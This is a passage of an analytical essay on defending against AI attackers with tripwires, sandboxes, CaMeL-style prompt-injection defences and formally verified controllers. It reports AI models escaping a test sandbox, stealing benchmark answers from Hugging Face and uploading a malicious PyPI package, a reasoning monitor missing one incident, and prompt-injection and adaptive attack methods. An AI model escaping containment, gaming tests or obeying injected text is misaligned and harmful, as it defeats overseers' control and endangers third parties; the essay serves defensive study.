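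Traps made people 22% less likely to go for real weaknesses but had no significant effect on the models, which tended to choose both. The white paper therefore recommends deception for detecting AI attackers but not for misdirecting them. It is less clear that the models are more gullible than people, because they also did 1.8 times as well at identifying real weaknesses and may simply have marked more of everything. They faced no penalty for marking a trap, whereas touching one in a real attack can end the attack.

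In *Optional Traps*, Ghifiardi (2026) let small models attack a working system. In the first test, a model ignored every decoy and stole the protected records in six requests, because a debugging page leaked the real key. Ghifiardi then ran 20 sessions with each of three setups.

| Setup | Records stolen | Attacker detected and cut off |
|---|---|---|
| Leak left open | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Leak closed | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
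| Leak closed, fake key planted in its place | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

All of the prevention came from closing the leak, and the fake key added detection. The failed decoys in the first test also show that a decoy has to be placed where the attacker needs to go. To find that place, defenders need to know what the system exposes, which is capability knowledge.

In *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents*, Roh, Ryu and colleagues (2026) used tripwires to stop attacks that would otherwise have worked. Before each attack, two Claude agents read a web application's code and planned fake pages and credentials for it. If a visitor used one of these fakes, or sent a recognisable attack to a predicted weak point, a router redirected all their later requests to an isolated copy of the application.

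On 40 applications with known vulnerabilities, this defence reduced successful attacks by Claude Opus 4.8 from 26 to 5. Successful attacks by ARTEX, an attack program that criminals and spies have used, fell from 20 to none, although only 31 of the defended runs were valid. On 20 new applications, ARTEX's successes fell from 15 to none. In about half of its defended runs, ARTEX's exploit worked, but only on the copy.

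Roh and colleagues also tried adding a language model that studied the attacker's traffic and planted new bait during the attack. This made no significant difference against ARTEX, though there was little left to improve. The results don't show that a restricted system could plan the fakes, because Claude, which planned them, isn't restricted and had notes on how Opus 4.8 attacked the first 40 applications.

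Lures that leave the real weakness within reach have had mixed results. *AgentTrap* (2026) gives the attacking agent a series of misleading responses, which reduced successful attacks only from 95.8% to 79.2%. *AgentSnare* (2026) builds new fake files and services in response to each thing the agent tries. Four attacking models had up to three attempts at each of 15 applications, and none broke into the real target. This result is the best evidence that a lure can do more than raise an alarm, but nobody has compared *AgentSnare* directly with Roh and colleagues' simpler fakes.

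Other defences exploit weaknesses particular to language models. *Cloak, Honey, Trap* (Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky, 2025) describes defences that use models' biases, limited memory and problems with how they split up text. Some honeypots hide instructions meant to hijack the attacking agent, but developers increasingly train models to resist these. *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence that instead makes the agent write something, such as a record of a change, before it can collect the bait. About 90% of the time, the defence can tell which of 15 models is attacking from the agent's stated identity and writing style. This requires samples of each model's writing, so a restricted system could not use it.

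### Attackers who expect a trap

Attackers can learn to recognise deception. *Rouxii* (Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reports that its attacking agent's rate of correctly identifying open-source honeypots rose from 19% to 97% after the agent's makers told it what to look for. *LLM-Based Penetration Testing in the Presence of Honeypots* (Xie, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues, 2026) found that an agent that weighs its suspicions wastes less effort on decoys.

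Attackers' ability to recognise decoys hurts lures more than tripwires. In Xie and colleagues' test, which had only 20 machines, eight of them honeypots, the agent recognised half of the honeypots on its first check. It could recognise the others only after breaking in, and by then a tripwire would have raised the alarm. A fake credential on a real machine is also harder to spot than a fake machine. But someone who already knows which credential is real, such as an insider, never needs to touch the fake one.

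Cost and safety are further objections. *SoK* (Bridges and Mitchell, 2025) describes a long-standing conflict between making a honeypot realistic and keeping it safe to run, since an intruder may be able to misuse a realistic system. A planted password avoids this conflict and costs almost nothing. Even Roh and colleagues' plans typically cost only $2.00 to $2.40 per application, plus the cost of running the copy.

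False alarms may be a bigger problem. In one of Ghifiardi's tests, a legitimate AI agent had the correct key but used one that looked leaked instead, and the system cut it off. Defenders who assume that no legitimate user will touch a tripwire are therefore predicting how users will behave. They can check that prediction by recording who touches the tripwire for a while before they let the alarm block anyone. They can also keep blocks short, as Ghifiardi did with a 15-minute limit.

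Most of these studies are also small. Zero thefts in 20 sessions is compatible with a true theft rate of up to 16%, and Ghifiardi's models were far weaker than today's best. Together, the experiments support tripwires more strongly than any one of them does alone, because professional hackers, small models and Claude Opus 4.8 all ran into them.

### What would a ban on lures cost?

A defender who used only tripwires would lose little detection. The decoy alerts in the Tularosa study and the fake key in Ghifiardi's depended on realistic, well-placed fakes, not on any theory of bias. The defender would lose the ability to identify the attacking model, perhaps some of AgentSnare's ability to keep agents away from real targets, and any benefit of adding bias triggers to plain decoys, which nobody has measured. This is probably a small loss for a company that cuts intruders off within seconds,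 but delaying them matters more to a company where nobody reads alerts over the weekend.

A restricted system could generate the fake credentials, use a map of the network to decide where to put them, and watch for anyone who touches them. It would struggle to write a convincing fake memo, but people could write one or reuse an old one. An AI that designed lures for human intruders would have to learn which false documents people believe, and it could use the same knowledge to deceive its overseers.

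## Does defending against AI attackers require knowledge of AI systems?

Several of the attackers that used planted passwords in those experiments were AI agents, and AI agents have also broken into real organisations. A restricted system may not model other AI systems or itself, so it might have to defend against attackers built much like it without knowing how it or they work.

### An espionage campaign run largely by Claude

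In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed a group using its coding agent, Claude Code, to spy on about 30 organisations, including technology companies, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the spying to a Chinese state-sponsored group and confirms a handful of successful break-ins. People picked the targets, and Claude then mapped the networks, looked for vulnerabilities, tried stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data, at times performing several operations a second. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work.

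Some security experts criticised Anthropic's report. Kevin Beaumont complained that it included no technical traces that would let other defenders look for the same intruders, and said existing tools already detect the techniques it described. heise's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* quotes another researcher, Daniel Card, who called the report a marketing stunt. In CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein of Anthropic says that people built the software that directed Claude, and that this was the hardest part. They also had to check Claude's findings, since it sometimes reported passwords that didn't work. Klein thought the campaign would have taken a team of about ten without Claude.

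Outsiders still can't check the figure of 80% to 90%. But if Beaumont is right about the techniques, defenders could have caught these spies without knowing that an AI was doing most of the work.

### Tests that reached the real internet

Events in 2026 removed most of the doubt that AI can carry out such attacks with little human help. In July, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced that an autonomous agent had broken into its systems. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the agent got in through a malicious dataset, collected passwords and spread to several groups of machines over a weekend. The company recorded more than 17,000 of the agent's actions.

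Five days later OpenAI (2026) revealed that the intruders were its own models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype. OpenAI had been testing their hacking skills in an environment with no direct internet access, where they could install software only through an intermediary program. The models found a previously unknown flaw in that program and used it to get out. They then inferred that Hugging Face might have the answers to the test, and stole them. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the models ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers. They also read 956 stored secrets inside OpenAI, including credentials from its security monitoring tool.

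Anthropic then searched its records and eventually found four incidents, all in tests built by the same partner. Claude had been told that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to get into a security company's database. In July Anthropic described the incidents it had found by then as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. By September it had concluded that the models had discounted strong evidence to the contrary and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt to hide their actions and no goal beyond the exercise.

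Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) attributes Meta's incident to a configuration error as well. Google has confirmed that Gemini hacked three companies during a test in May, according to a news story quoted by the programmer Willison (2026).

Knowing attackers' goals would have been little use to Hugging Face here, because a security team that ranked its likely attackers by motive would be unlikely to have listed an AI agent looking for the answers to a test. Criminals with more familiar motives use agents too. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) describes a suspected criminal who built a team of agents from a coding chatbot and written instructions, and stole thousands of credentials in under six hours.

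### Tedious or impossible?

Carlini and colleagues distinguish defences that make an attack tedious from those that put up a hard barrier. They expect the first kind to become considerably weaker, because a model running at large scale gets through tedious steps quickly.

Suppose a website protects an account with a six-digit code. Few people would try a million codes by hand, but a program that tries ten a second will finish in 28 hours. If the website locks the account after ten wrong codes, an attacker's chance of guessing the code is one in 100,000, however patient they are. Attackers have had programs for guessing codes for decades. AI lets them also automate work that needs some judgement at each step, such as reading hundreds of files of code or deciding what else a stolen password might open.

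Slow patching is a more important example. A company that takes a month to install a security update is relying, perhaps without realising it, on attackers needing longer than that to turn the update into an attack. Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos Preview a list of 100 known vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel. The model picked 40 that looked exploitable and wrote working exploits for more than half of them. It wrote some of its other exploits in hours that professional testers said would have taken them weeks.

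The company's prediction of a month assumed human attackers. Experts who can write such attacks are scarce, charge for their time, and get bored and give up. A defence that works by making attacks slow and tedious therefore contains a model of human attackers, even if nobody wrote it down, and that model is wrong for an AI. After the weekend intrusion, Hugging Face changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

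If AI made every step of an attack a thousand times cheaper, an attack that used to take $50,000 of expert labour would cost $50, and a defender who had relied on that expense for protection would have almost none left. A cipher would lose only about ten bits of security. Guessing a 128-bit key would cost as much as guessing a 118-bit key did before, and making the key ten bits longer would restore the margin.

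Hard barriers still work against AI attackers, but only if their assumptions hold. Carlini and colleagues give the example of KASLR, a technique that loads the kernel at a random place in memory so that an attacker doesn't know what to overwrite. Mythos Preview got past it by using a second vulnerability to read the secret location. KASLR depends on that secret, and an AI can keep searching for a leak for a long time. Linux's combined defences did hold against remote attacks. Mythos Preview found many kernel bugs that a remote attacker could trigger, but after several thousand scans it could not exploit any of them. Its successful attacks started from a program already running on the machine.

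seL4's integrity theorem covers any program, so it applies just as well to one that contains a language model. An engineer who builds a sandbox on it can treat the AI inside as arbitrary software and ignore how it reasons. Anthropic believes that none of its four incidents would have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. OpenAI's environment was cut off except for one intermediary program, which became part of the trusted base and had a flaw. Checking such a program is ordinary verification work that a restricted system could do without knowing that the sandbox is for an AI.

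### Text that gives orders

AI systems also need defending. Suppose an AI agent handles someone's email. The owner's request and the contents of the messages both reach the model as text, and nothing reliably marks which is the instruction. An attacker can therefore email the agent an instruction to forward last month's invoices to a certain address, and the agent may do it. This is called prompt injection. It differs from a jailbreak, in which the user misleads the model, as the spies did when they told Claude they worked for security firms.

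Many defences try to make the model better at ignoring such text. Some repeat the owner's request after the untrusted message, some train the model on examples of past attacks, and others use a second model as a filter. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 of these defences, most of which had originally been reported to stop almost all attacks. But the usual tests relied on fixed lists of old attacks or on weak automatic ones that weren't adapted to the defence. Nasr and colleagues designed attacks for each defence and gave them plenty of computing power. In one method, a language model suggests changes to the attack text, the researchers' software scores the results, and the best versions go into the next round. The researchers also ran a competition with more than 500 human attackers.

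All 12 defences failed, most of them over 90% of the time. Two of them only changed the wording of the prompt. The benchmark's standard attacks succeeded against these two as little as 1% of the time, while the adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time. One of the two repeats the user's request to keep the model's attention on it. An attack got past this defence by presenting the malicious task as an access check that the agent had to complete before it could do what the user wanted.

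Nasr and colleagues don't count a defence as secure if a cluster of ordinary AI chips can beat it in a day. By that standard, all 12 defences only make attacks harder, though they may still be worth having as one layer among several. Hansen (2025) told Congress that Google trains Gemini on attacks that its own automatic attacker finds, and adds filters and limits on what the system can do. He called this an ongoing process. Each round of training requires finding out how one particular model misreads text. That is behavioural knowledge of an AI, so a restricted system couldn't run the training.

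### Assuming that the model will be fooled

In *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues took a different approach with a system called CaMeL. It limits what untrusted text can trigger, whatever the text says. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which describes a successor, explains the parts. If a user asks CaMeL to pay the plumber's latest invoice, it might work like this:

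1. A first model sees only the user's request. It writes a plan as a short program: find the invoice, extract the account number and the amount, make the payment.
2. A second model reads the invoice and returns the two numbers. It can't use any tools, and the first model never sees the invoice.
3. Ordinary software runs the plan and labels each value with where it came from and who may read it.
4. Before the payment, a fixed policy checks the labels. It might reject an account number taken from an email unless the user has confirmed it.

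If the invoice contains an order to forward the user's messages, nothing happens, because the plan has no step that forwards messages. Willison had already proposed separating the two models this way. But separation alone doesn't stop the invoice from making the second model return the attacker's account number, so the labels and the policy deal with that.

A security key protects a user even if they believe a fake login page is real, and CaMeL similarly protects an agent even if its second model treats everything it reads as true. CaMeL's designers had to know that a language model may follow instructions in any text it is given, but not which wording would make it do so. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) notes that the system treats the model as a black box, so a company can use CaMeL with a model it can't inspect or retrain.

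The protection makes an agent somewhat less useful. Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark of everyday tasks such as handling email and bank transfers. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with provable security, compared with 84% for an undefended system, and processed nearly three times as much text. It struggles most with requests like "do whatever my manager's email asks", where the untrusted text is meant to determine the plan. Someone also has to write the policies, and if these require confirmation too often, users may start approving everything.

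*Operationalizing CaMeL* criticises writing the plans in Python, because software can't easily predict everything a Python program will do. *CaMeLoT* adds rules in temporal logic, which describes the order in which things may happen, so that software can check a plan before running it.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) extends the guarantee to teams of agents, where one injected agent might pass the attack to the others. The cryptographer Matthew Green, whom Willison quotes, thinks that personal agents connected through email and shared documents would provide everything needed for a worm, a program that spreads by itself. In the extended system, untrusted text can't get into the written instructions that one agent gives another, but it can still affect which branch of a plan they follow. If the plan is to pay overdue invoices today and others next week, an attacker gets paid sooner by writing "overdue".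 Every branch therefore has to be acceptable even when an attacker picks it. Invoices for work that nobody did also remain a problem, one that existed before AI agents.

A restricted system could design and verify the software that runs the plans and checks the labels. It would need to be told only that one component may return any output.

### Attackers built like the defender

Detecting an AI intruder often requires no knowledge of AI. Elastic, which sells detection software, says its existing rules watch for the kinds of action the agent took at Hugging Face, such as collecting credentials and moving between groups of machines. Elastic has an interest in saying so, but its claim fits what Beaumont said about the earlier campaign. Hugging Face used language models to sort its alerts, and later to reconstruct the attack from its records in hours instead of days. The commercial models it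 first tried refused to analyse the attack commands, so it ran an open model, GLM-5.2, on its own machines. Much of this work is technical analysis of logs, which a restricted system might do well.

An AI company can also check its own agent for misbehaviour by reading the agent's written reasoning. This requires knowledge of AI, and it can fail. When Anthropic replayed its three main incidents, new monitors that read the models' reasoning caught two but missed the one involving Mythos 5, because the monitor concluded from the model's reasoning that the target was simulated. A monitor that only checked whether a package had been uploaded to the real PyPI could not have made this mistake.

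Attribution depends much more on knowing about attackers. Hugging Face could see that its intruder was an AI agent, but not which model was behind it. The public learned that from OpenAI. In the 2025 campaign, Anthropic's clues included the attackers' working hours, which ran from nine to six, with weekends and a Chinese holiday off. Those were the human operators' habits. A fully autonomous agent wouldn't have them, though it may leave other traces. In May, Google linked some attack code to an AI model, and a former NSA cybersecurity director told reporters that the evidence was the closest thing yet to a fingerprint, according to Quartz (2026). A restricted system couldn't recognise such evidence, for the same reason it couldn't identify an agent by its writing style.

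Forecasting what attackers will be able to do also requires studying AI. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models' hacking abilities since 2023. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports a significant improvement on simulated attacks with many steps. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* cites a British government assessment that such capabilities now double every four months, compared with every eight months before. It also cites an estimate that Chinese models are seven months behind American ones, which gives defenders a rough idea of how soon an ability will spread. People can pass on some of this as capability knowledge, such as attempts per hour and cost per attempt. It is harder to express "as skilled as next year's best model" as a number, and a worst-case guarantee is more valuable when nobody can quantify the attacker's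 skill.

The ban on self-models also stops the restricted system from searching for its own weak points, which it may share with other AI systems. Christian Szegedy and colleagues found in 2013 that tiny changes to a picture could make a neural network misidentify it, and that separately trained networks often misidentified the same altered picture. An attacker with no access to the restricted system might therefore practise on a similar one. Since the restricted system can't test itself, someone else has to. Its owners can also treat it as CaMeL treats the second model, by assuming that an attacker may control its output. Proof checkers already treat proofs this way, but no comparable check exists for a design that people can judge only by looking at it.

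The owners can still learn about attackers from a system that has no information about them. If they ask it to break a design and it succeeds within an hour, a similar AI could probably do the same. A failure is weaker evidence, since an attacker may have information that the restricted system lacks, such as how the staff choose their passwords.

The ban also makes the restricted system less dangerous as an attacker. OpenAI's models used their knowledge of AI companies to guess where the answers to their test might be. A system without that knowledge might still have escaped from the sandbox, but it would have had much more trouble working out where to go next.

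## Can people keep the knowledge of attackers and leave the rest to a restricted AI?

For most of the defences described so far, people could find out what attackers do and write it down as a number, a list or a theorem, which left the system with an engineering problem. Some AI safety researchers want to make this division of labour the normal way of using powerful AI. Most of them want to use the AI's work without having to trust it, rather than to keep it ignorant of people.

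### World model, specification and verifier

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) describe a family of designs with three parts. A world model is a mathematical description of how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings. A specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier checks that the AI, or a single output, meets the specification in every situation the world model allows, or puts an upper limit on the chance that it won't. No output takes effect until the verifier approves it.

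In their example of translating C into Rust, Dalrymple and colleagues specify that the new program must match the old one and lack certain kinds of vulnerability. They put the threat model in the world model.

The world model can also include people without modelling their psychology. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest listing everything a person might do and making the verifier check each possibility, however unlikely. A car-park barrier designed this way has to be safe whether the driver waits, reverses or accelerates.

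A guarantee of this kind is only as good as the world model. Suppose the model has at most an ε chance of being wrong in each time step. A plan that is provably safe for n steps in the model is then safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in 10,000 per day, this lower bound is 96% for one year but only 69% for ten. An attacker will look for the places where the model is wrong, so a defender can't estimate ε from past accidents.

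One of the AI systems that Dalrymple and colleagues propose comes close to a restricted system. It would learn only from mathematics and computer science, and its only action would be to add proved facts to a library. But they would use ordinary language models to turn the existing literature into formal statements for it.

### Safeguarded AI

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is spending £59 million on a programme to develop these ideas. In *Safeguarded AI*, Dalrymple (2024) planned a "gatekeeper" that would let an autonomous AI act only within agreed limits. Every guarantee depended on the world models, so teams of people would audit them.

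ARIA has since changed course twice. In November 2025 it cancelled an £18 million project to develop specialised AI for the programme. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that ordinary frontier models were likely to gain the necessary skills soon anyway. ARIA then moved its main applications from areas such as power grids and supply chains to cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page gives the rapid progress of frontier AI as the reason, and adds that ARIA had originally hoped developers might keep risky models off the open market, but they had not.

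Ammann, who took over from Dalrymple as director, sets out the current plan in *Safeguarded AI*. Large numbers of AI agents would write the models and proofs, and people would audit the specifications and assumptions. Ammann cites an earlier American programme, HACMS, in which verified components such as seL4 withstood sustained red-team attacks on real vehicles, including a manned helicopter.

In May 2026 ARIA offered £20 million for work on verified security software. Its call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), describes three to six "blue teams" working in eight-week cycles. Each team spends six weeks building and verifying a component, an independent red team attacks it for a week, and the last week is for review. ARIA wants the red team because a specification may be incomplete and a threat model may omit real attacks. The programme doesn't cover social engineering, misconfiguration,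 compromised suppliers or physical side channels. ARIA estimates that the attacks the programme covers account for 30% to 40% of the cost of cyberattacks. In November the *Safeguarded AI* funding page still didn't name the winning teams.

The blue teams will presumably use frontier models, so their results won't show whether a restricted system could do the AI's share.

### Can a proof cover the physical world?

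*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) makes the boldest case for this approach. However intelligent an AI becomes, it can't prove a false theorem or do the provably impossible, and checking its proofs takes little computation, whatever the AI's intentions. Tegmark and Omohundro would build the checks into hardware. A DNA synthesiser would need a proof that the order was safe before it ran, and a drone would need its own proof before taking off. Someone planning to spread a virus would then have to get past several such checks. People would still control the specifications, with AI helping to make them complete.

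Some of these specifications would protect less than they seem to. Tegmark and Omohundro think it is quite easy to specify that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials. But a caller who persuades a help desk to reset someone's password then has valid credentials, so letting them in would satisfy the specification. They also report that the code meant to prevent an unauthorised launch of American nuclear missiles was 00000000 for 15 years. A proof that the missiles wouldn't launch without the right code could have been correct during that time, but it wouldn't have stopped someone from guessing the code.

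In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) objects that proofs are about symbols, while the dangers are in the physical world. Engineers verified the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021, but their proof didn't cover a short circuit or the landing itself. Dickson cites an analysis in which software accounts for about 20% of the risk of failure on Mars missions, so perfect software would still leave about 80% of the risk.

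Biology is even harder to model. Dickson argues that predicting precisely whether a new virus is harmful would require simulating a whole human body over several years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes of a single, very simple cell. Even with a perfect proof, the owner of a DNA synthesiser couldn't easily tell whether their machine matched the one the proof described. Dickson expects AI to help find proofs but sees little evidence that it will soon solve the modelling problem.

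Martinez Suñe replied that the approach doesn't require a failure rate of zero, since a specification can allow a stated probability of harm. A commenter on Dickson's article added that nobody needs to simulate a body to show that a machine can't make certain known pathogens. Dalrymple and colleagues had already argued that every safety strategy relies on beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least makes those beliefs explicit. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists such models as a research area but describes those based on physical laws as still hard to build.

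I think Dickson is right about new viruses and misinformation, another of his examples, because a proof would have to cover everything an output might do to anyone. Defence is often a narrower problem. To show that a program withstands attack, an engineer must model the program, its inputs and the machine it runs on, but not everyone the program might affect. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who criticises the wider programme in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, broadly supports using AI to write verified software, though not as a substitute for work on AI safety. Dickson also thinks verified code is worthwhile for water treatment plants.

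### A water plant's controller

In February 2021 an operator at the water plant in Oldsmar, Florida, saw the lye setting jump from 100 to 11,100 parts per million and changed it back. Officials blamed a hacker, but two years later a former city manager said an employee had probably made a mistake. A controller that rejects dangerous settings would protect the town in either case.

Suppose a similar plant treats 10,000 litres of water a minute and adds 100 milligrams of lye per litre to make the water less corrosive. People give a restricted system the following information:

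- The water must never leave with more than 150 milligrams of lye per litre.
- An attacker can send the controller any command, but can't alter the pump or the flow meter.
- An operator may press any button at any time.

The system models the pump and pipes, writes the controller's code and proves that the code keeps to the limit. The code multiplies 150 milligrams by the measured flow and blocks any higher dose. The system also lists its assumptions, such as that the lye is as strong as labelled and that the flow meter is accurate. Checking these takes regular inspections, as Dickson would expect.

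Then somebody discovers that an attacker can rewrite the flow meter's software. If the meter reports 40,000 litres a minute, the controller will allow four times the limit, or 600 milligrams per litre. People change the threat model so that an attacker can set any one meter to any value. The old proof no longer works, so the system adds a second meter and uses the lower reading. At least one meter is still accurate, so the lower reading can't exceed the true flow, and the dose stays within the limit.

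But the attacker could have ordered a dose of zero all along, because nobody had set a minimum. Without lye, the water might dissolve lead from old pipes. Suppose people now require at least 50 milligrams of lye per litre. Two meters are no longer enough, because if their readings differ, the controller can't determine which is right. With three, it can use the middle reading, which is always the true flow because two of the meters are accurate and give the same reading.

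| Design | Possible dose if the attacker can send any command | Possible dose if the attacker also controls one meter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum only, one meter | 0 to 150 mg per litre | 0 to whatever the pump can deliver |
| Maximum only, lower of two readings | 0 to 150 | 0 to 150 |
| Maximum and minimum, middle of three readings | 50 to 150 | 50 to 150 |

The restricted system needs no model of the attacker's or the operator's mind, because the plant's limits hold for any sequence of button presses. This avoids a problem raised in a comment on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, Ammann's reply to Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds. The commenter asked how anyone could produce a sound model of human psychology. The disadvantage of the method is that operators can't override the limits in an emergency. It would also be useless for a chatbot, since almost any sentence is dangerous if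 the listener might react in any way at all.

Dalrymple and colleagues recommend watching for signs that the world model is wrong and having a simpler backup system ready to take over. For example, the plant could sound an alarm when its meters disagree. A commenter on Ammann's reply objected that monitoring would be "entirely pointless" if there were a real guarantee. But every guarantee here depends on assumptions, and if two meters fail at once, disagreement between them may be the only warning.

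### What the specification gives away

A restricted system can learn something about people from its instructions. In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant list this problem under "implicit human models" and mention work by Rohin Shah and colleagues on inferring preferences from the state of the world. For example, a robot that finds an unbroken vase in the middle of a busy room can infer that people have been walking around it.

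In the same way, the water plant's threat model shows that somebody might want to poison the town. A rule that two people must approve a change suggests that one person may be careless or dishonest. Vulnerability records reveal more, because they show which mistakes programmers make and which of those attackers exploit. A raw log of the 2025 espionage campaign would even have shown the operators' office hours.

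The amount of text gives a rough idea of how serious this leak is. The trusted specifications and machine model for Signal run to about 26,000 lines, or perhaps a megabyte. Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), or roughly 60 terabytes, 60 million times as much. From a megabyte about keys and processors, an AI could infer that people make mistakes, but it could hardly learn how to persuade a particular manager. People can reduce the leak further by removing names, comments and times, and by replacing an account of an attack with the code before and after the fix.

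If the system has already learned about people in training, however, removing information about them from its instructions won't help much. Developers would have to filter its training data too, and the best evidence on that comes from biology. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on data filtered to remove biological hazards. The filtered models resisted further training on up to 300 million tokens of the missing material, and did no worse on unrelated tests. But they could still use the dangerous information when it was in their prompt, so filtering wouldn't stop a restricted system from using whatever a threat model reveals.

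In 2026, as a test, Neil Rathi and Alec Radford tried to keep medical knowledge out of models by filtering individual tokens, instead of whole documents, from the training data. On medical text, their largest filtered model did about as well as an ordinary model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power.

Both experiments removed knowledge of a subject, and software can look for text about a subject by its vocabulary. Knowledge of how people think has no distinctive vocabulary, and a model can pick it up from novels and emails, but also from a badly designed form or the order of items in a menu. The experiments make it more plausible that developers could keep a model ignorant of, say, phishing techniques. They are much weaker evidence about whether a model could remain ignorant of people and still be a good engineer.

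### Keeping up with AI attackers

If AI hacking skills double every four months, as the British government estimates, they grow by more than a third during one of ARIA's eight-week cycles. But much of a good threat model doesn't depend on the attacker's skill. For example, the assumption that the attacker can send any command covers next year's AI as well as this year's. Only statements about what an attacker can't do, such as alter the flow meter, or can't do quickly, go out of date. People can keep the list of those statements short and review it first.

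People may get little warning of a new kind of attack. Google's researchers told chip makers about the Spectre flaw in June 2017, seven months before the public found out. If an attacker's AI found the next such flaw, defenders would get no warning. Once people have changed the threat model, the restricted system can identify which proofs relied on the old assumption and redo only those. Today's AI needed four weeks for the whole Signal project, so a single controller should take far less time.

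The water plant's slowest step may be buying and installing the new meters. In the meantime, the plant could fit a pump that can't deliver more than 1.5 kilograms of lye a minute. At normal flow, that keeps the dose within the limit, whatever the software does.

### Who notices a missing assumption?

Nobody set a minimum dose until late in the example, and the proofs didn't reveal the omission. A restricted system can find some gaps by dropping its assumptions one at a time and reporting what goes wrong. It could have warned that a false flow reading would let too much lye through, without knowing how anyone might falsify the reading. Ammann wants tools that show human auditors such counterexamples and hidden assumptions. But a restricted system can't warn about something missing from its world model, such as a technician who connects to the plant from a home laptop.

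ARIA's answer is the red team, which can watch a blue team's work for six weeks before attacking it. Its members can look for that laptop, but they will be dealing with three to five blue teams at once, and each attack lasts only a week.

The owners could also ask a second, unrestricted AI to write the specifications. It would know far more about attackers and work faster than people. Dalrymple and colleagues expect AI to suggest specifications, criticise them and find cases where two versions differ. But Kumar and Garrabrant say that avoiding human models means only people, or systems that don't model humans, may turn a task into a specification. An AI that can predict what reviewers overlook could leave a gap where they won't see it. The restricted system would then follow the specification exactly, and its valid proof might make the reviewers less suspicious.

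A safer arrangement would let the second AI only make the specification stricter. It could propose new attacker powers or new outcomes to forbid, while people kept everything already on the list. A guarantee against an attacker who controls a meter also covers one who doesn't, so a mistaken suggestion might lead the plant to install an unnecessary meter but wouldn't weaken the original guarantee.

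This rule limits the damage but doesn't prevent all of it. A hostile AI could add demands until the only remaining design had a flaw that nobody had forbidden. It could also stay silent about a real attack, which would be harmful if people had stopped looking for attacks themselves. People should therefore continue their own search. They should also write any suggestion they accept in formal notation, so that the second AI can't pass its knowledge of people to the restricted system.

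If the second AI is used only as a critic, most of the safety benefit remains. If it writes the specifications on its own, the owners again depend on an AI that can model its reviewers, and they gain little from restricting the first AI. Ammann accepts that how much people can rely on AI for this work depends on how well aligned the AI is, and is still asking whether frontier models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030.
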